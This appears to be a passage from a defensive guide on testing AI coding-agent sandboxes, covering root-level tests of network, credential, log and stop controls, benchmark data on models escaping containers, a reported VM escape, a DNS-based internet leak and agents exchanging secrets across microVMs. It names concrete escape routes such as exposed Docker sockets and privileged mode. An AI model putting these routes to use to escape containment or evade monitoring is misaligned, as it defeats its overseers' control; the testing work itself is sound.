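A testable claim about the separation specifies the tester's level of root access, the action, the protected item and where to look for the result. "The agent cannot read the repository token" is too vague. A more specific version is "After a tester with root access to the virtual machine has pushed code, a search of the machine's disk and memory does not find the token."

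Suppose the developer in the running example uses the mixed layout recommended earlier. The work container, a firewall and a log writer run in the virtual machine. The proxy for network requests and credentials runs on the laptop, along with a program that receives log entries. The virtual machine has a private copy of the project and no other access to the laptop's files.

The tester works on a copy of the virtual machine with the same kernel, container image, mounts and allowlist. The key and token come from test accounts, so losing them does no harm. The tester also needs a small server on the internet that is not on the allowlist, and a file containing a unique phrase in the developer's home directory. The expected results are:

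| Statement | With container root | With VM root | Where to look |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No request reaches the test server | True | True | The test server's log |
| The key and token are nowhere in the virtual machine | True | True | Its disk and memory |
| The agent cannot use the token to change a second repository | True | True | The second repository |
| Log entries on the laptop stay unchanged | True | True | The laptop |
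| The log includes every command the tester runs | True | False | The tester's own notes |
| The developer can stop the machine within ten seconds | True | True | The laptop |
| Nobody in the virtual machine can read the file with the unique phrase | True | True | A search for the phrase |

The "False" is there because VM root can stop the log writer. If the log stays complete after the tester tries to stop the writer, something is wrong with the test, and the tester may not have VM root.

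If the credential proxy and the network rule were inside the virtual machine, the developer should expect "False" for the first three statements with VM root as well.

### Granting root instead of seeking it

The procedure has four steps:

1. Do the agent's normal job. Install the package, build the image, send a prompt to the model API and push to the permitted branch. A machine with no network connection would pass most of the checks in the table, but it would be useless.
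2. Open a shell in the work container as root and check every statement.
3. Become root in the virtual machine and check every statement again.
4. Save the results, delete the copy and revoke the test credentials.

From an administrator's account in the virtual machine, these commands open the two shells:

```bash
docker exec -u 0 -it work bash   # container root
sudo -i                          # VM root
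```

A control that holds against a tester with VM root should also hold against an agent that gets VM root through a kernel flaw, including one that nobody has discovered yet. The procedure can't show how hard it would be for the agent to get VM root.

Checking at both levels can reveal problems that a single check would miss. For example, a search from an ordinary account in Cowork's virtual machine would have missed SharedRoot, but the same search as root should have revealed it.

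OpenAI has used this approach on a much larger scale. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026, describes using the company's strongest models to attack its own defences. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* reports that the agents worked on isolated copies of OpenAI's infrastructure and had its source code and configuration details. In some extra tests, OpenAI started an agent outside its sandbox, past the monitors and in full control of its host machine, to check whether it could still reach the internet.

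### Checking the five controls

To test the network rule, the tester should use root access on the VM to delete the firewall rules and proxy settings, then try to contact the test server by name and by numeric address. Name lookups need a separate check. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* reports that on September 20, an OpenAI agent got limited internet access through a misconfigured name-lookup service. The tester can look up a name in a domain they own and see whether the query reaches that domain's name server.

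The tester should also send a request to the model API with a key from a second test account. The proxy should refuse the request or replace the key. If it does neither, the setup has the same weakness that allowed the file upload from Cowork.

**Credentials.** The search for the key and token should come after the agent's normal job, because a badly designed proxy might pass a credential into the virtual machine only when the agent needs it. If the hypervisor can save the machine's memory and disk as uncompressed files, the tester can search both from the laptop:

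```bash
grep -a -c "sk-test-4821" vm-memory.img vm-disk.img
```

Both counts should be zero. This search covers every process and hidden directory, whichever account owns it. The tester should repeat it for the encoded form that some web requests use. The search could still miss a compressed or encrypted copy, so two zeros are strong evidence but not proof that no copy is present.

To test logging, the tester uses root access on the VM to delete the local log and stop the log writer. The earlier entries should remain on the laptop, and the laptop should raise an alarm when new ones stop arriving.

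**Stop control.** The tester starts a program that contacts the package server every second, then stops the virtual machine from the laptop. The proxy's log shows the time of the last request. Any automatic stop needs its own test, because testing only the alarm would not reveal a fault in the stop. Diario TI reports that in the September incident, monitoring software detected the agent's behaviour in less than 15 minutes, but the automatic stop failed, and staff cancelled the run by hand about two and a half hours later.

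To test the file rule, the tester searches the virtual machine for the unique phrase. If the laptop shares any directory as read-only, the tester also tries to create a file there from the virtual machine and then looks for it on the laptop, because the two may apply different settings.

### Planting a dummy credential and opening a path

A "blocked" result can be misleading, because the test server may have been switched off or the tester may have mistyped the key in the search. Laboratories guard against this by including a sample they know should test positive. A sandbox test can do the same with a dummy credential that the search should find and a deliberately opened path that should let a connection through.

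A dummy credential is a string that looks like a key but gives access to nothing. The tester puts one in the developer's home directory on the laptop and a different one in a file in the virtual machine. A search of the virtual machine should find only the second one. If it finds neither, the tester can't conclude anything about the real credentials.

To open a path, the tester adds the test server to the copy's allowlist and repeats the network check. The request should now reach the server and appear in the proxy's log. If the proxy is supposed to detect leaked keys, the tester can send the dummy credential to the server and check whether the proxy raises an alarm. The tester then removes the allowlist entry and confirms that the connection fails again. The tester should do all of this on the copy, because a path left open on the developer's working machine would be a real weakness.

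*DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of how software agents use memory across sessions, included a small test of this kind. Its developers planted a canary, a marker that reveals a leak if it turns up where it should not, and ran three isolation tests, all of which passed. The container had no access to the benchmark's hidden files, and neither the agent nor the model that judged it could reach the canary, although both still worked. If isolation is unavailable, the benchmark records a failure instead of running the agent without it.

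*DreamBench-SWE* also specifies that only the files were isolated, not the network. Making and testing a narrow claim like this is better than calling the whole environment "isolated".

### Repeating the test after every change

The developer should run the whole test again after any change to the kernel, container image, mounts, allowlist or sandbox software. A new image might include a saved token, and a new allowlist entry might permit uploads as well as downloads. A successful test of Docker Sandboxes 0.34 would not have revealed the flaw in later versions that left some read-only directories writable.

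A script can do most of the testing, and some ready-made checks exist. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes SandboxEval, which runs untrusted code in an AI testing framework and checks for leaked data, unauthorized file changes and unwanted network access. The developer would still have to add checks for the credential proxy, the log and the stop control.

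### How often models escape from containers

SandboxEscapeBench, which the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released in March 2026, measures how well models escape from containers. Its results can help a developer judge how likely an agent is to get from container root to VM root.

In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026), Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues put each container inside a virtual machine and stored a secret phrase, called a flag, in the virtual machine's own files. A model succeeds only if it submits the exact phrase. A model that escapes from the container is still inside the virtual machine, so the researchers' computers stay protected.

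The benchmark has 18 scenarios, each with a known weakness. Four concern orchestration software such as Kubernetes, eight concern the runtime (the software and settings that start a container), and six concern the kernel and the isolation it provides. In most scenarios the model has root in the container. It is told to escape but not which weakness to look for.

A security expert rated each scenario from 1, an obvious configuration mistake, to 5, a flaw that would take an experienced professional one to two hours to exploit. In the first round, each model had five attempts at each scenario and could use up to 2.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The researchers later gave newer models up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts:

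| Model | Token limit | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 67 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 100 | 100 | 41 | 0 | 0 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 100 | 100 | 41 | 0 | 14 | 52 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 100 | 87 | 66 | 0 | 47 | 64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 100 | 100 | 69 | 0 | 33 | 66 |
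| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 100 | 100 | 71 | 0 | 47 | 68 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 100 | 100 | 86 | 30 | 87 | 84 |

The mistakes at level 1 are privileged mode, an exposed Docker socket and a writable mount of a system directory. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 exploited them every time. GPT-5 succeeded in 29 of 39 runtime attempts but only 10 of 30 kernel attempts and 5 of 20 orchestration attempts, because it rarely exploited flaws in the software itself.

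UK AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* said in March that no model had solved the hardest scenarios, although the full results show that Opus 4.5 solved one of them twice. That summary is now out of date, because Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, solved every scenario at least once. It succeeded in 37 of 40 runtime attempts, 26 of 30 kernel attempts and 13 of 20 orchestration attempts. Its results were weakest on the two level 4 scenarios, both in orchestration, and no other model solved either of them.

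Some of this improvement comes from the larger token limit. Marchand and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in tokens raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. The newer models had 40 times as many tokens as the older ones, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better skills. Many of the original attempts cost only about a dollar, so an attacker could afford many more. The researchers warn that failure at one token limit does not rule out success at a higher one.

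The researchers put a weakness in every scenario, so the benchmark measures the models' skill, not the strength of a carefully configured container. Its results strongly support following the configuration steps described earlier, which remove the mistakes that models exploit most reliably, and updating the kernel promptly. Marchand and colleagues go further and recommend treating ordinary Docker isolation as insufficient by default.

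Even experts find it difficult to build a sandbox without unintended openings. While the researchers were developing the benchmark, models found four unplanned routes to the flag, two of which relied on default login settings in the outer virtual machine. The researchers look for such routes by reading the records of successful attempts, and developers should do the same because a pass or fail result alone would not reveal them.

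The benchmark does not cover escapes from a virtual machine. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) noted in June that no equivalent test measured agents' abilities against gVisor, Firecracker and similar systems.

### When the virtual machine itself fails

Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) reported in August that GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model with strong hacking skills, had escaped from an ordinary virtual machine on a Linux computer.

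One researcher ran this experiment on one computer. The agent program also started outside the virtual machine and logged in to it, which may have made the host easier to study. The result is still serious for every layout that relies on a hypervisor, and it changes what the developer should do in three ways.

The virtual machine should have fewer devices and features, because even a display adds code that the agent can attack. Trail of Bits also tested the model against Firecracker. The model crashed the computer but did not escape in the time it had. It might have escaped with more time, but Firecracker was clearly harder to break.

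A developer who runs a capable agent should choose a host system that gets new kernels and virtualization software quickly. The researcher's host ran an older, stable version of Linux that still received security fixes, but some fixes had not reached it. Others had never been labeled as security fixes, so its maintainers had no particular reason to include them.

Finally, something should still protect the most valuable items if the agent escapes. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which Marchand and colleagues cite, recommends a hypervisor as the minimum and a restricted container inside it. The container adds a second boundary, so the agent has to escape twice. For credentials, a second boundary could be a separate computer that runs the proxy, or a protected second machine like the one Abdollahi and colleagues designed. Trail of Bits also recommends limiting how long an agent can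 run and giving it a fresh environment each time.

The tester can also cover this case by logging in to a spare laptop under the account that runs the virtual machine and checking every statement a third time. Only the protections that other machines enforce are likely to hold.

### What a clean result shows

Suppose a developer also pays for an escape test, and the agent never escapes in *n* runs. If the runs are independent and each has the same probability *p* of an escape, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this probability 5%, since any higher value would make it less than 5%. Solving gives 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large.

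| Runs without an escape | 95% upper bound on the escape rate |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 45% |
| 60 | About 5% |
| 300 | About 1% |

Marchand and colleagues ran five attempts per scenario and used a slightly different formula, which puts the upper limit on the success rate at 43% when all five fail. A score of zero for one model on one scenario is therefore weak evidence that the model can't solve it.

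Even a 1% success rate per escape attempt may be too high. At that rate, an agent that tried to escape 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Escapes should be much rarer in ordinary work, because most agents don't try to escape in most of their jobs, but an escape test does not measure how often they happen there.

The bound also applies only to the model, token limit, instructions and software in the test, and only if the agent really tried. In the first round of SandboxEscapeBench, GPT-5.2 gave up before reaching its token limit in 92% of its failed attempts. Crashes also need separate treatment. In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed attempts, the sandbox had stopped responding after the model damaged it. The researchers reasonably counted these as failures to escape, since a crash would attract attention in real use, but the crashes are poor evidence that the sandbox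 would have held.

Runs by a persistent agent are not independent. If the agent keeps notes, or a file from one run remains in the next, run 200 can build on what the agent learned in the previous 199. The developer then has one long attempt instead of 200 short ones, and the formula for a single attempt gives an upper bound of 95%, which is almost uninformative.

Cooperating agents cause the same problem. If 300 agents work in 30 teams of ten and share what they find, the developer has at most 30 independent results, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 10%. Separate sandboxes may not prevent agents from sharing. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) points out that in the July incident, the package proxy was a channel between the sandboxes as well as the way out of them. In OpenAI's later tests, agents in separate microVMs on the same hardware exchanged secrets without a network connection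 or shared files. Tom's Hardware notes that OpenAI had asked them to do this and usually gave them a hint or a method.

To keep runs independent, the tester should start each one from a fresh copy of the virtual machine, with no shared storage, package cache or notes, and preferably on different hardware. A real attacker would not accept those limits, so a few long attempts in which agents can remember and cooperate are also useful, though more for finding flaws than for estimating a success rate.

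### Questions for a supplier

A company that buys a sandbox usually can't run all of these tests itself. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that outside evaluators at an AI developer could run live tests of how easily agents escape, what a compromised program can reach, and whether anyone would detect an escape. They could also review activity logs and changes to the agents' permissions. Most of these checks would work equally well at a sandbox supplier.

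TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, by the head of the software company Coder, recommends rating each control from 0 to 4. A score of 1 means that the agent can ignore the control, 2 that separate software enforces it, and 3 that the kernel enforces it irreversibly. The scale helps expose controls that depend on the agent's cooperation, but it can be misleading when the agent has root in the virtual machine. A rule in the virtual machine's own kernel would score 3 but fail against an agent with root there, while a proxy on the laptop might score only 2 and still hold. A reviewer should therefore ask where each control runs before asking for its score.

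These questions cover the main points:

1. Which control services share a kernel with the agent?
2. If the agent had root over its whole virtual machine, which controls would still hold? Has anyone tested this by granting that access?
3. Which of the host's files can the virtual machine's root account reach, including any that ordinary accounts cannot see?
4. For each allowlist entry, which functions and which accounts can the agent use?
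5. Do real credentials ever enter the virtual machine, and what can the agent do with those that stay outside?
6. Which log entries would survive a takeover of the virtual machine, and who could change them?
7. In the last drill, how long did it take to detect the problem and stop the agent? Did the automatic stop work?
8. How soon do fixes for the kernel and hypervisor reach customers, including fixes without a security label?
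9. In the last escape test, which model did the testers use, with what token limit and how many independent runs? How many runs ended in a crash?
10. Did the test include a planted credential and an opened path, and did the testers detect both?
11. Which changes to the product lead to a new test, and can customers see the failures as well as the passes?
12. Can the reviewer have root on a test copy and repeat the checks?
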